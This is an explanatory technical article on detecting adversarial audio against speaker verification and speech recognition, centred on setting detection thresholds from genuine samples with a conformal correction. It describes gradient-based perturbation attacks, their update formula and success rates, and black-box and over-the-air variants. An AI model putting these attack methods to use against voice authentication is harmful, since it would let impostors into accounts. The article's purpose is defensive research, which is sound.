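# Detecting adversarial audio with a threshold set only on genuine samples

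## Adversarial audio and the detectors that look for it

An adversarial audio sample is a recording altered very slightly to make a speech system err, while a human listener notices little or nothing. A bank's telephone line may accept a stranger as the account holder, or a transcription program may output a sentence that nobody spoke. One defence is to place a detector in front of the system that computes a detection score for each incoming recording and flags the recording if the score passes a threshold. Some designers set that threshold using only genuine samples, meaning recordings that nobody has altered to mislead the system. They choose it so that a small share of genuine samples, such as 1%, lands above it, which requires no examples of attacks. Most of the evidence on this procedure comes from speaker verification, where *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by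 Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) sets it out formally.

### From a recording to a decision

Speaker verification, which papers shorten to ASV, decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. A customer enrols by recording a few utterances, and the system later compares each new recording with those. In the verifier of Wu and colleagues the software first slices the waveform into overlapping frames, 25 milliseconds long and 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the energy of each frame in 64 frequency bands. A neural network then condenses the whole table into one vector, the speaker embedding. Training has shaped the network so that two recordings of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, and the last step is to take the cosine of the angle between the new vector and the enrolled one. All of this folds into a single function,

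$$s = f(x_t, x_e),$$

where $x_t$ is the test recording, $x_e$ the enrolment recording and $s$ the similarity score. If $s$ reaches the acceptance threshold, the system accepts the speaker.

Researchers test a verifier on pairs of recordings called trials. In a target trial both recordings come from the same speaker, and in a non-target trial they come from different speakers. Raising the acceptance threshold makes the verifier reject more target trials and accept fewer non-target ones. The equal error rate, or EER, is the value at which these two error rates meet, and a lower EER is better. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports EERs of 1.25%, 0.85%, 0.70% and 0.20% for four current verifiers on unattacked recordings from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube videos.

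Speech recognition has a more complicated output because it has to produce text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the audio frames into a sequence of vectors and a decoder turns those into probabilities over characters or pieces of words. In the simplest scheme, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the model gives every frame a probability for each character and for a blank. The software then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, instead produces one token at a time, based on the audio and the tokens before it. Recent systems such as Qwen3-ASR use a large language model as the decoder (*Phonemes vs. Projectors*, 2026).

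The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It is now very low on clean read speech. *Emilia2* (2026) reports 2.35% for a Qwen3-ASR model on 2,620 utterances from LibriSpeech, a standard test collection. A verifier produces a single number that a detector can reuse, but a recogniser produces a string of words, so the detector has to get its number from somewhere else.

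### What the attacker changes

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The paper is about images, but the definition also applies to audio. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the waveform $x$ and keeps every sample of $\delta$ within $\pm\epsilon$, a limit called the attack budget.

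Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) were among the first to try this on speaker verification, in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*. By perturbing spectral features, they raised the share of impostors that one system accepted from 1.46% to 69.76%. They also asked listeners to match a third clip to either the unperturbed or the attacked version, and the listeners got 54% right, where guessing would give 50%. Both versions had gone through the same lossy reconstruction from features to sound, so the test shows that the perturbation is hard to hear but is weaker evidence of how the attacked clip would compare with the untouched recording.

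Attacks on speech recognition damage the transcript. An attacker may want to generate text, suppress it or distort it (Shen, 2025, *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*). *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example on Whisper Large with the sentence "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". Random noise changed only "roaming", to "blooming". The paper's attack produced a transcript that starts "and olympics and are on the path to a free world" and ends by repeating "have fun watching people?" three times.

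A computed perturbation changes the similarity score much more than random noise does. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ moves the score by the sum of $\delta_i g_i over all the samples of the waveform, where the gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the score rises with sample $i$. Random noise gives terms of both signs, which mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the gradient can choose the sign of each $\delta_i$ so that every term moves the score in the desired direction. For a recording of $n$ samples, the advantage can reach a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, or roughly 126 for one second of speech at 16,000 samples per second.

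The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced for images, applies this idea repeatedly. Wu and colleagues used it on speech:

$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x^{k} \pm \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f(x^{k}, x_e))\big).$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the similarity score, moves every sample of the waveform by a small amount $\alpha$, and clips any sample that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. The change is added in a non-target trial, to raise the score, and subtracted in a target trial, to get the rightful speaker rejected. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 5$, the attack takes five steps. If the unit is one level of 16-bit audio, which seems likely because both values are whole numbers, no sample moves by more than about 0.015% of full scale.

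### An equal error rate above 50%

On the VoxCeleb1 test trials, this attack raised the verifier's EER from 2.88% to 74.04% at $\epsilon = 5$, 90.57% at $\epsilon = 10$, and 99.33% at $\epsilon = 20$.

These EERs are above the 50% that a verifier would get by ignoring the audio and guessing, because the attack reverses the order of the target and non-target scores. Suppose it lowers the scores of target trials from about 0.7 to about 0.2 and raises those of non-target trials from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Any acceptance threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 then rejects all the target trials and accepts all the non-target ones, so both error rates, and therefore the EER, are 100%.

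Attacking only the non-target trials can cause the reversal. In *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), this raised the EER from 1.4% to 73.2%. So a stranger's recording, once optimised directly towards the enrolled voice, often scores higher than a second genuine recording of the enrolled speaker.

The EER of 73.2% assumes a new acceptance threshold, chosen after the attack to balance the two error rates. A deployed system keeps its old threshold, so the share of impostors it accepts may differ from 73.2%. If the attack alters only non-target trials, that share can be higher than the EER, while rightful users get in as often as before.

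Newer verifiers are more accurate on genuine speech but no safer against attack. In 2026, Bai and colleagues used 200 attack steps to push their four systems to EERs of around 80% in most cases. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed above 30 decibels, so the perturbation had less than a thousandth of the power of the speech. The number of steps matters as well as the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ held fixed, a version of the iterative method with momentum gave one verifier an EER of 26.70% after 10 steps, 69.35% after 50 and 81.20% after 200.

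### What the attacker knows

All of these were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate category for grey-box attackers, who can see similarity scores but not parameters, though many papers call this black-box too.

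One black-box method is to query the system repeatedly and estimate the gradient from its outputs. FAKEBOB, an attack of this kind, succeeded on 76.60% of attempts in the 2026 tests, with a somewhat louder perturbation. The other method is to build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Kreuk and colleagues did this with a substitute trained on different speech and different features, and false acceptances still rose from 12% to 46%.

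Transfer is much less dependable in speech recognition. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tried four black-box methods, built on CTC models, against Whisper, and on average they raised its word error rate by about half a percentage point or less. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) built its attacks on a small Whisper model, and they did transfer to larger and smaller Whisper models and to CTC models. However, its method alters speech features and re-synthesises the whole recording, so a limit on how far each waveform sample may move does not really describe it. People transcribed the resulting audio with a word error rate of 5.47%.

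An attacker may also have to play the recording through a loudspeaker into a microphone, and room echo and noise can spoil a delicate perturbation. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a network to simulate this playback and used it when computing the attack, which kept a success rate of at least 33.5%.

### Adversarial samples are not cloned voices

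Most public discussion of fake audio concerns attacks that use speech resembling the victim's, rather than adversarial samples. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), from a series of public challenges on detecting fake speech, lists four such attacks: impersonation, replaying a recording, converting one voice into another, and synthesising speech from text. An adversarial sample can sound like speaker A to a listener while the verifier accepts it as speaker B. Detectors for replayed or synthetic speech, usually called countermeasures, look for traces of playback or synthesis. A recording of a real person with a tiny perturbation added may have no such traces, and a well-made clone may contain no perturbation for an adversarial detector to find, so a bank worried about both kinds of attack needs both kinds of detector.

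Adversarial audio and synthetic speech overlap somewhat. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) passed some synthetic and converted speech through filters designed to mislead the verifier or the countermeasure, and they call the result an adversarial attack. Kamel and colleagues compare how pressing the two threats are and conclude that adversarial perturbations work well with full access to the model but often fail over the air, while cloned voices need no such access and routinely fool people as well as machines.

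### Retrain, purify or detect

*The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences against adversarial samples into three groups. The first changes the model, usually by training it on adversarial samples, which requires generating attacks and retraining for every verifier in use.

Purification leaves the verifier unchanged and cleans every recording before verification, for example by adding noise and then removing it with a generative model. The cleaning also makes the verifier less accurate on genuine speech. In the 2026 tests, a purifier called AudioPure cut the EER under the 200-step momentum attack from 81.20% to 3.85%, but raised the EER on genuine speech from 1.25% to 2.90%. Another purifier, DAP, raised the EER on genuine speech only to 1.65%, but the EER under the attack was still 20.30%.

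A detector rejects the recordings it flags and passes the rest on unchanged. Bai and colleagues prefer purification, partly because a detector needs a threshold, and the right threshold may differ between models and between kinds of audio. This objection is fair, and it is serious for any detector calibrated on genuine samples. But purification alone doesn't flag attacks, so an operator who relies on it may never learn that someone is attacking the system.

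A detector consists of a score and a threshold. *MDD*, for instance, reconstructs each recording, runs the verifier on both versions, and takes the score difference $d = |s - s'|$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the similarity scores before and after reconstruction. Reconstruction should barely change the score of a genuine sample, but it should remove the perturbation from an adversarial one and change its score a lot. The detector flags the recording if $d$ exceeds the detection threshold $\tau$, which is separate from the verifier's acceptance threshold. Raising $\tau$ reduces false positives, where the detector flags genuine samples, but lets more adversarial samples through.

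The designer can measure the first error much more easily than the second. Genuine speech is plentiful, and Tabrej and colleagues put Whisper's training data alone at 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Adversarial samples are slow to generate, and the designer can make them only with known attacks. AdvSV 2.0, the dataset that Wang and colleagues built for testing detectors, has 628,000 adversarial samples aimed at eight verifiers, all made with four attack methods. A detector that learns from these samples may miss a fifth method. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the designer does not know which attack will be used, and compute $\tau$ from genuine samples only. The designer chooses the false positive rate, and the detection rate then depends on the score and the attack.

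## Setting the threshold from genuine samples

The designer gets from a chosen false positive rate to a number $\tau$ in six steps:

1. Choose the genuine population, meaning the speakers, equipment and kinds of trial that the detector will meet, and collect genuine samples from it. Put some aside for a later check. The rest are the calibration set.
2. Compute the detection score of every sample in the calibration set, using the same software that will run in service.
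3. Fix the target false positive rate $\alpha$.
4. Compute $\tau$ from the calibration scores and $\alpha$.
5. Freeze $\tau$ and everything that affects the score.
6. Run the frozen detector on the genuine samples put aside, and compare the share it flags with $\alpha$.

The designer uses adversarial samples only afterwards, to measure the detection rate. Bai and colleagues still did this in 2026 when they tested several purifiers as detectors. For each purifier, they computed a threshold on unattacked trials at $\alpha = 1\%$ and applied it to trials attacked with 50 gradient steps. The detection rates were between 93.40% and 96.60%. Each purifier needs its own threshold because a score difference of 0.05 may be ordinary for one that adds a lot of noise and very unusual for one that hardly changes the audio.

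The designer should fix $\alpha$ before looking at any detection rates. Otherwise, they may lower $\tau$ until the detector catches a particular attack, which makes the threshold depend on that attack. A strict $\alpha$ can substantially reduce the detection rate. When Wu and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.1%, the detection rate of their best detector fell from 89.33% to 68.58% at an attack budget of $\epsilon = 5$, but only from 99.76% to 96.04% at $\epsilon = 20$.

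The verifier, the software that transforms the audio, and the settings of both have to be frozen along with $\tau$, because the score difference depends on all of them. Updating any of them means recomputing $\tau$.

### The two rates, and the test behind them

Wu and colleagues define both rates as simple counts. Let $T_{gen}$ be a set of genuine samples, $T_{adv}$ a set of adversarial samples, and $d(x)$ the detection score of recording $x$. Then

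$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in T_{gen} : d(x) > \tau\}|}{|T_{gen}|}, \qquad \mathrm{DR}(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in T_{adv} : d(x) > \tau\}|}{|T_{adv}|},$$

where the bars denote the number of elements in a set. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine samples that score above $\tau$, and the detection rate (DR) is the share of adversarial samples that do. The inequality is strict, so a recording that scores exactly $\tau$ passes. This matters more than it might seem to, because designers usually end up setting $\tau$ equal to one of the calibration scores.

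This is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the recording is genuine, and the detector rejects it when $d(x) > \tau$. The significance level is $\alpha$, and the detection rate for a particular attack is the test's power against that attack. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies the general problem of testing whether a new observation comes from the same distribution as a set of clean ones. "From the same distribution" is a more exact null hypothesis than "genuine", because the detector can only compare a recording with its calibration set. A genuine call over a terrible phone line may be flagged simply because the calibration set contains nothing like it.

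As with any significance test, passing doesn't prove that a recording is genuine, since some attacks produce low scores. Likewise, $\alpha$ is the share of genuine samples that the detector flags, not the share of flags that are false. In a week with no attacks, every flag is false, however small $\alpha$ is.

### Three published rules

The papers agree on the two rates but not on how to get $\tau$ from them. A small invented example makes the differences easy to see. Suppose the calibration set has 20 genuine samples with these detection scores:

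0.004, 0.006, 0.007, 0.009, 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.015, 0.016, 0.018, 0.020, 0.022, 0.025, 0.027, 0.031, 0.036, 0.042, 0.051, 0.068, 0.095.

Suppose also that five adversarial samples score 0.045, 0.060, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.41. With 20 genuine samples, the false positive rate on the calibration set is always a multiple of 5%. It drops by 5 percentage points each time $\tau$ rises to the next genuine score and stays constant in between.

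Wu and colleagues require equality:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 10\%$, exactly two genuine scores must lie above $\tau$. Any value from 0.051 up to, but not including, 0.068 satisfies this, so the formula gives an interval rather than a single threshold. The detection rate is 80% at $\tau = 0.051$ but 60% at $\tau = 0.065$, because the higher threshold misses the adversarial sample that scores 0.060. At $\alpha = 8\%$ the equation has no solution, because 8% of 20 is not a whole number.

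This also happens with real data. Wu and colleagues used four target rates on the VoxCeleb1 test list, which has 37,720 trials. Only the 5% target gives a whole number of trials, 1,886, while 1% would be 377.2. Rounding to the nearest trial changes the rate by less than 0.003 percentage points, which doesn't harm their results, but anyone who programs the rule has to decide how to round. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) use the same equation in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*.

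Bai and colleagues, in *MDD*, take the smallest threshold that keeps the rate at or below the target:

$$\tau = \min\{\tau : \mathrm{FPR}(\tau) \le \alpha\}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ has exactly one value for any $\alpha$ below 100%. In the example, $\alpha = 10\%$ gives $\tau = 0.051$ and a detection rate of 80%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 8% gives $\tau = 0.068$, which flags 5% of the genuine samples and 60% of the adversarial ones.

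Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *LMD*, whose detector masks parts of the spectrogram, choose the threshold whose rate is nearest to the target:

$$\tau = \arg\min_\tau |\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) - \alpha|.$$

At $\alpha = 8\%$, the possible rate of 10% is two percentage points away and 5% is three away, so this rule gives 10%. The detector then flags more genuine samples than the designer agreed to. The designer also still has to choose from an interval again, since every $\tau$ from 0.051 up to 0.068 gives 10%.

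The *MDD* rule is the best of these because it gives a single number and its false positive rate never exceeds $\alpha$ on the calibration set, although the rate usually does exceed $\alpha$ on new recordings.

### Why new samples exceed the target

At $\alpha = 10\%$ the *MDD* rule sets $\tau$ to 0.051, the third largest of the 20 genuine scores. The detector is expected to flag 14.3% of new genuine samples, although only two of the 20 scores (10%) lie above $\tau$.

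This follows from ranking the score of one new genuine sample from the same source together with the 20 original scores. The new sample differs from the others only in coming last, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks. It exceeds the third largest of the original 20 exactly when it is among the three largest of the 21, which has probability 3/21, or 14.3%.

Placed on a line, the 20 scores divide it into 21 gaps, including the stretches below the smallest score and above the largest. The new score is equally likely to land in any gap, whatever its width. Three of the gaps lie above the threshold of 0.051, so the chance of exceeding it is 3 in 21. The naive estimate of 2 in 20 is wrong because it counts the scores above the threshold instead of the gaps.

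In general, if $\tau$ is the $k$-th largest of $n$ calibration scores, then

$$P(d_{new} > \tau) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The argument assumes only that the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on the order in which they are listed. Independent samples from a single distribution satisfy this, whatever the distribution's shape. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the central fact that the ranks of exchangeable variables are uniformly distributed, and *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) derives the resulting bound on the error rate. If scores can tie, as word counts can, the probability is at most $k/(n+1)$, provided that the detector flags only scores strictly above $\tau$.

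The 14.3% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new samples. The true rate for a threshold set from any particular 20 scores may be well above or below that, but it varies less between sets as they get larger.

### The conformal correction

The remedy is to choose $k$ so that $k/(n+1)$ is no more than $\alpha$:

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example $\alpha(n+1)$ is 2.1, so $k = 2$ and $\tau$ moves up to the second largest score, 0.068. The expected false positive rate becomes 2/21, or 9.5%. The detector now misses the adversarial sample at 0.060, so the detection rate falls from 80% to 60%. If $\alpha(n+1)$ is less than 1, the calibration set is too small for the target, and no finite threshold comes with the guarantee.

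This rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods dating from 1999 that use a calibration set to give a model's outputs a guaranteed error rate. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, states the guarantee for the version with a separate calibration set, credits it to a 2005 work that he wrote with others, and calls it "almost obvious". *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies it to the case that matters here, where the calibration data are clean and a new point may be an outlier. It sets the threshold at the quantile of level

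$$\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n}$$

of the calibration scores, with the numerator rounded up. For the 20 scores the numerator is 19, and the 19th smallest score is 0.068, as before.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the extra 1 with a replacement lemma. The lemma shows that a new score is at or below the $t$-quantile of all $n+1$ scores, including itself, exactly when it is at or below the $t(1 + 1/n)$-quantile of the $n$ old scores. The correction therefore has the same effect as adding the new recording's score to the list before taking the quantile.

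Small implementation details can produce the wrong threshold. NumPy's quantile function interpolates between scores by default, and for the 20 scores at a level of 0.9 it returns 0.0527, which is neither threshold. The formula in the text of *A Gentle Introduction* is correct, but a misplaced bracket in one code listing makes the code divide by $n$ before rounding up. The level is then 1 for ordinary values of $n$ and $\alpha$, so the code returns the largest calibration score.

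Bates and colleagues express the same rule through p-values. They give outliers low scores, so the inequality has to be reversed for a detector whose high scores are suspicious:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : d_i \ge d(x)\}|}{n+1}.$$

The detector flags the recording if $p(x) \le \alpha$. Two of the 20 genuine scores are at least 0.060, so the adversarial sample with that score has a p-value of 3/21, or 0.143, and is not flagged at $\alpha = 10\%$. The samples that score 0.11, 0.30 and 0.41 all have a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, which is the lowest that 20 calibration samples can give. An operator can log p-values to record how unusual each recording was, but all recordings that score above the largest calibration score get the same p-value, whether they are slightly odd or extreme.

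The table lists the four highest places at which a designer might put $\tau$ in the example.

| $\tau$ | Calibration samples flagged | Expected share of new genuine samples flagged | Detection rate | Rule that can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 15% | 19.0% | 100% | none at $\alpha$ = 8% or 10% |
| 0.051 | 10% | 14.3% | 80% | smallest valid $\tau$ at 10%; nearest rate at 8% or 10%; equality at 10% |
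| 0.068 | 5% | 9.5% | 60% | smallest valid $\tau$ at 8%; conformal at 10% |
| 0.095 | 0% | 4.8% | 60% | conformal at 8% |

The correction shrinks quickly with more samples, unless $\alpha$ is very small. With 1,000 calibration samples and $\alpha = 1\%$, the *MDD* rule puts $\tau$ at the 11th largest score, for an expected rate of 11/1,001, or 1.10%. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$ it puts $\tau$ at the second largest score, and the expected rate is 0.20%, twice the target. With all 37,720 VoxCeleb1 trials and $\alpha = 1\%$, the expected rate is 1.002%. So the correction would hardly change the published results on large trial lists, but a company that tests a detector on a few hundred recordings should use it, since it takes almost no computation.

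Detectors outside audio also use the uncorrected rule. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) detects attacks on models that take both images and text. It scores an image by counting the attack-related features the image activates inside the model, and it sets the threshold at the plain $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the scores from a held-out set of clean images. The paper states that this falsely flags at most a fraction $\alpha$ of clean samples. That is true of the images used to set the threshold, but the guarantee for new images requires the $n+1$ correction.

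### Keeping the calibration samples separate

Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. Many detectors reconstruct the audio with a neural network trained on genuine speech. If the same recordings are also used for calibration, the network may reconstruct them unusually well, which makes their scores too small and $\tau$ too low. The detector then flags too many new customers. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by training the score on one part of the clean data and calibrating on the other. In speaker verification, Wu and colleagues likewise trained their network on a part of VoxCeleb1 that does not overlap with the test trials, and the training set in *LMD* has no speakers in common with its test list.

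Choosing between detectors can do similar damage. Chen, Du and colleagues compared 15 variants of neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress and decompress sound. If a designer does the same and keeps the codec that gives the smallest scores on the calibration set, its scores are probably low partly by luck, so the designer should set its threshold on fresh samples.

The $k/(n+1)$ result may hold only approximately when the genuine samples include repeated recordings of the same people. The VoxCeleb1 test list, for example, has more than 37,000 trials but only 40 speakers. Scores from one speaker may resemble each other because of that person's voice or microphone, in which case a trial by a new customer is not exchangeable with trials by those 40 people.

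The check on held-out genuine samples can reveal all of these mistakes, as long as those samples are properly separated from the ones used to set the threshold. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake video detectors, splits its real footage in half by person and recording session, so that windows from one session don't end up in both halves. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in one half and measures the false positive rate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends repeating the split many times at random, which takes little computation because the designer can store the scores and reshuffle them. For speech, it would be better to keep each speaker's recordings together when reshuffling.

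If the held-out rate is far above $\alpha$, the designer should look for the cause. Raising $\tau$ until the held-out samples pass would turn them into a second calibration set, so the designer would need new recordings for an independent check.

The false positive rates in the adversarial audio papers generally don't come from such a check. Wu and colleagues define the false positive rate on the genuine test trials and choose the threshold from those same trials, and *LMD* also uses one genuine set for both. The rate therefore has to match the target, apart from rounding. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors at equal strictness, but it doesn't measure how many of a bank's customers the detector would flag next month.

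### Which genuine samples to use

An impostor who speaks into the phone without altering the audio also produces a genuine sample. The claim of identity is false, but the recording contains no perturbation, and the verifier is meant to reject the speaker. Calibration sets therefore normally contain both target and non-target trials. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for detectors of fake speech and uses "bona fide" for both kinds of trial.

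The consequences of a false alarm, however, depend on the type of trial. Flagging a target trial locks out a rightful user, while flagging a non-target trial turns away an impostor whom the system should have rejected anyway. Kinnunen and colleagues assign the second error a cost of zero. Users lose nothing from it, though zero may be a little low for an operator who investigates every flag as a possible attack.

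A single false positive rate mixes the two:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \pi\,\mathrm{FPR}_{target} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}_{non\text{-}target},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of target trials in the genuine set. Researchers often make this share one half. *LMD* uses 500 trials of each kind, and Bai and colleagues drew 50 of each per enrolled speaker in 2026. Real traffic is likely to look very different. In an example from Kinnunen and colleagues, 99% of the requests to a bank come from the account holders. Suppose a detector flags 1.8% of target trials and 0.2% of non-target trials. On a balanced set its false positive rate is 1.0%, exactly on target, but at the bank it would be 1.78%.

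There is some reason to expect a gap in this direction. Kinnunen and colleagues note that countermeasures against fake speech usually give heavily overlapping scores to target and non-target trials, since a countermeasure examines only the test recording. The score difference $|s - s'|$, by contrast, also depends on the enrolment recording. If reconstruction reduced every similarity score by 3%, a target trial would go from 0.70 to 0.679, a difference of 0.021, and a non-target trial from 0.10 to 0.097, a difference of 0.003. Real reconstruction is less uniform, and the gap may be smaller or even reversed for some detectors. The designer can check by computing the two rates separately, and should report both.

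A pooled rate can hide differences between groups. In the 20-sample example, suppose that ten of the samples are target trials, including the two with the highest scores. At $\tau = 0.051$, the detector flags 20% of the target trials and none of the non-target trials, but the pooled rate is still 10%. Vovk makes the same point about a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, noting that neither group would be happy to hear its error rate described as 5%.

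The designer can address this by calibrating on target trials alone, so that $\alpha$ directly limits the share of rightful users whom the detector flags. If target trials do score higher, $\tau$ rises and the detector catches fewer attacks. A designer who wants both rates at or below $\alpha$ can compute a threshold from each kind of trial and apply the larger to every trial. The two thresholds can't be applied separately, because the kind of trial is unknown when the system runs.

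Separate thresholds work for groups that the system can recognise, such as calls from a landline and recordings from an app. *A Gentle Introduction* applies the conformal formula separately to each group, with $n$ equal to the number of calibration samples in that group. Pooled calibration doesn't guarantee the false positive rate within each group. *When Stillness Looks Fake* recalibrated 16 video detectors on each of three collections of real conversations, at an overall false positive rate of 5%. On one collection, all 16 still flagged people more often when they were not speaking than when they were, and 15 did so on each of the other two.

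The audio condition of the genuine samples also matters. In *LMD*, Chen, Wang and colleagues added white noise to their genuine samples until the signal-to-noise ratio matched that of the adversarial ones. This makes the comparison fair, because a detector can't score well just by picking out the noisier set. But the amount of noise depends on the attack, so a threshold calibrated on those samples isn't fully independent of the attack. For a system in service, the calibration set should contain the same kinds and levels of noise as customers' calls.

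## Scores from re-synthesised audio in speaker verification

With the threshold set on genuine samples, the detection rate depends on how well the detection score separates genuine from adversarial recordings. The main speaker verification studies all build on the score difference, the change in the similarity score when a transform alters the recording.

### Scoring a recording twice

For a test recording $x$ and an enrolment recording $x_e$, the detector works in four steps:

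1. The verifier computes $s = f(x, x_e)$.
2. A transform $T$ rebuilds or distorts the test recording, which gives $x' = T(x)$.
3. The same verifier computes $s' = f(x', x_e)$. The enrolment recording stays as it was.
4. The detector computes $d = |s - s'|$ and flags the recording if $d > \tau$.

If the recording passes, the system bases its decision on the original score $s$ and discards $x'$, so a transform that slightly damages the audio doesn't make the verifier less accurate. *Scalable Ensemble-Based Detection Method Against Adversarial Attacks for Speaker Verification* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the verifier's EER on genuine trials was 2.88% both with and without a detector.

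In an invented example, an impostor's unaltered recording scores 0.12 and its transformed copy scores 0.11, so $d$ is 0.01. An attack then raises the impostor's score to 0.62, and the transform lowers it to 0.35, so $d$ is 0.27. In a target trial, an attack might instead lower the rightful user's score from 0.68 to 0.20, and the transform might raise it to 0.41, so $d$ is 0.21. Because $d$ is an absolute difference, a threshold of 0.05 would flag both attacks and pass the unaltered recording.

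A good transform therefore barely changes the scores of genuine samples but greatly changes those of adversarial samples. It doesn't have to restore the score the recording had before the attack. In the example, 0.35 is still well above 0.12, and some verifiers would accept it. Purification is harder because it does have to restore the original score. In the 2021 experiments of Wu and colleagues, re-synthesis only reduced the verifier's EER under attack from 90.57% to 52.20% at $\epsilon = 10$, which is useless as a defence. Using the score difference from the same re-synthesis, they detected 94.76% of the adversarial samples at $\alpha = 1\%$.

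The two requirements are not symmetrical, because $\tau$ comes from the upper tail of the genuine score differences. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the 1% of genuine recordings whose scores change most under the transform determine the threshold for all the others. A transform that works very well on average but occasionally garbles a genuine voice can therefore make a poor detector.

### Rebuilding the waveform with a vocoder

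A vocoder turns a spectrogram back into a waveform. Wu and colleagues reduced each recording to a mel spectrogram, which holds the energy in 80 frequency bands every 12.5 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples per second, that is 80 numbers for every 200 samples. The spectrogram also omits phase, the position of each frequency component within its cycle. This reduction loses part of any perturbation made of tiny adjustments to individual samples, and the vocoder has to fill in the missing detail.

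The vocoder, Parallel WaveGAN, is a neural network that learned from genuine speech to produce waveforms that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. It is meant to fill in detail typical of genuine speech. This should change a genuine sample little, but replace part of the perturbation in an adversarial sample with something harmless. Training on VoxCeleb1 took about five days.

The verifier was a variant of x-vector, an older design for speaker embeddings, and the attack was the basic iterative method on the 37,720 VoxCeleb1 test trials. At $\epsilon = 10$, the detection rate was 94.76% at $\alpha = 1\%$ and 88.60% at $\alpha = 0.1\%$. Weaker attacks are harder to detect because they move the score less, which leaves less for the vocoder to undo. At $\epsilon = 5$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the rate was 81.60%.

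For comparison, the same study used Griffin-Lim, a classical algorithm that needs no training. It starts from a guess at the phase, then converts back and forth between waveform and spectrogram, restoring the known energies each time, until the two roughly agree. Applied to mel spectrograms, Griffin-Lim removed slightly more of the attack than the neural vocoder, leaving the verifier with an EER of 49.76% at $\epsilon = 10$, against 52.20% with the vocoder. But detection with Griffin-Lim caught only 75.04% of the adversarial samples at $\alpha = 1\%$, and 59.66% at 0.1%.

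Griffin-Lim distorts genuine speech more than the neural vocoder does, which spreads out the genuine score differences and raises the threshold $\tau$. The verifier's EER on re-synthesised genuine audio hardly reflects this, at 3.81% for Griffin-Lim and 3.39% for the neural vocoder, because EER depends only on how target and non-target scores rank against each other. A target trial whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 may leave the EER unchanged but still add a score difference of 0.20 to the calibration set.

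Wu and colleagues also ran their detector on recordings with Gaussian noise in place of an attack. At $\alpha = 1\%$ it flagged 0.97% of them, about the same as for clean recordings, so it was not simply reacting to noise.

The vocoder's training data matters more than the paper suggests. A second vocoder with the same design was trained on a separate dataset with six languages and more than 600 speakers, and Wu and colleagues describe its detection rates as very close to the first one's. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the two rates were close for strong attacks (97.96% and 98.92% for $\epsilon = 20$) but not for weaker ones (70.15% and 81.60% for $\epsilon = 5$).

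### Compressing the recording with a neural codec

A neural codec's encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists called codebooks, and a decoder turns those entries back into sound. Most current codecs use several codebooks in a row. The first supplies the entry closest to the vector, and each later one supplies the entry closest to the remaining error. Each extra codebook therefore adds detail and raises the bitrate.

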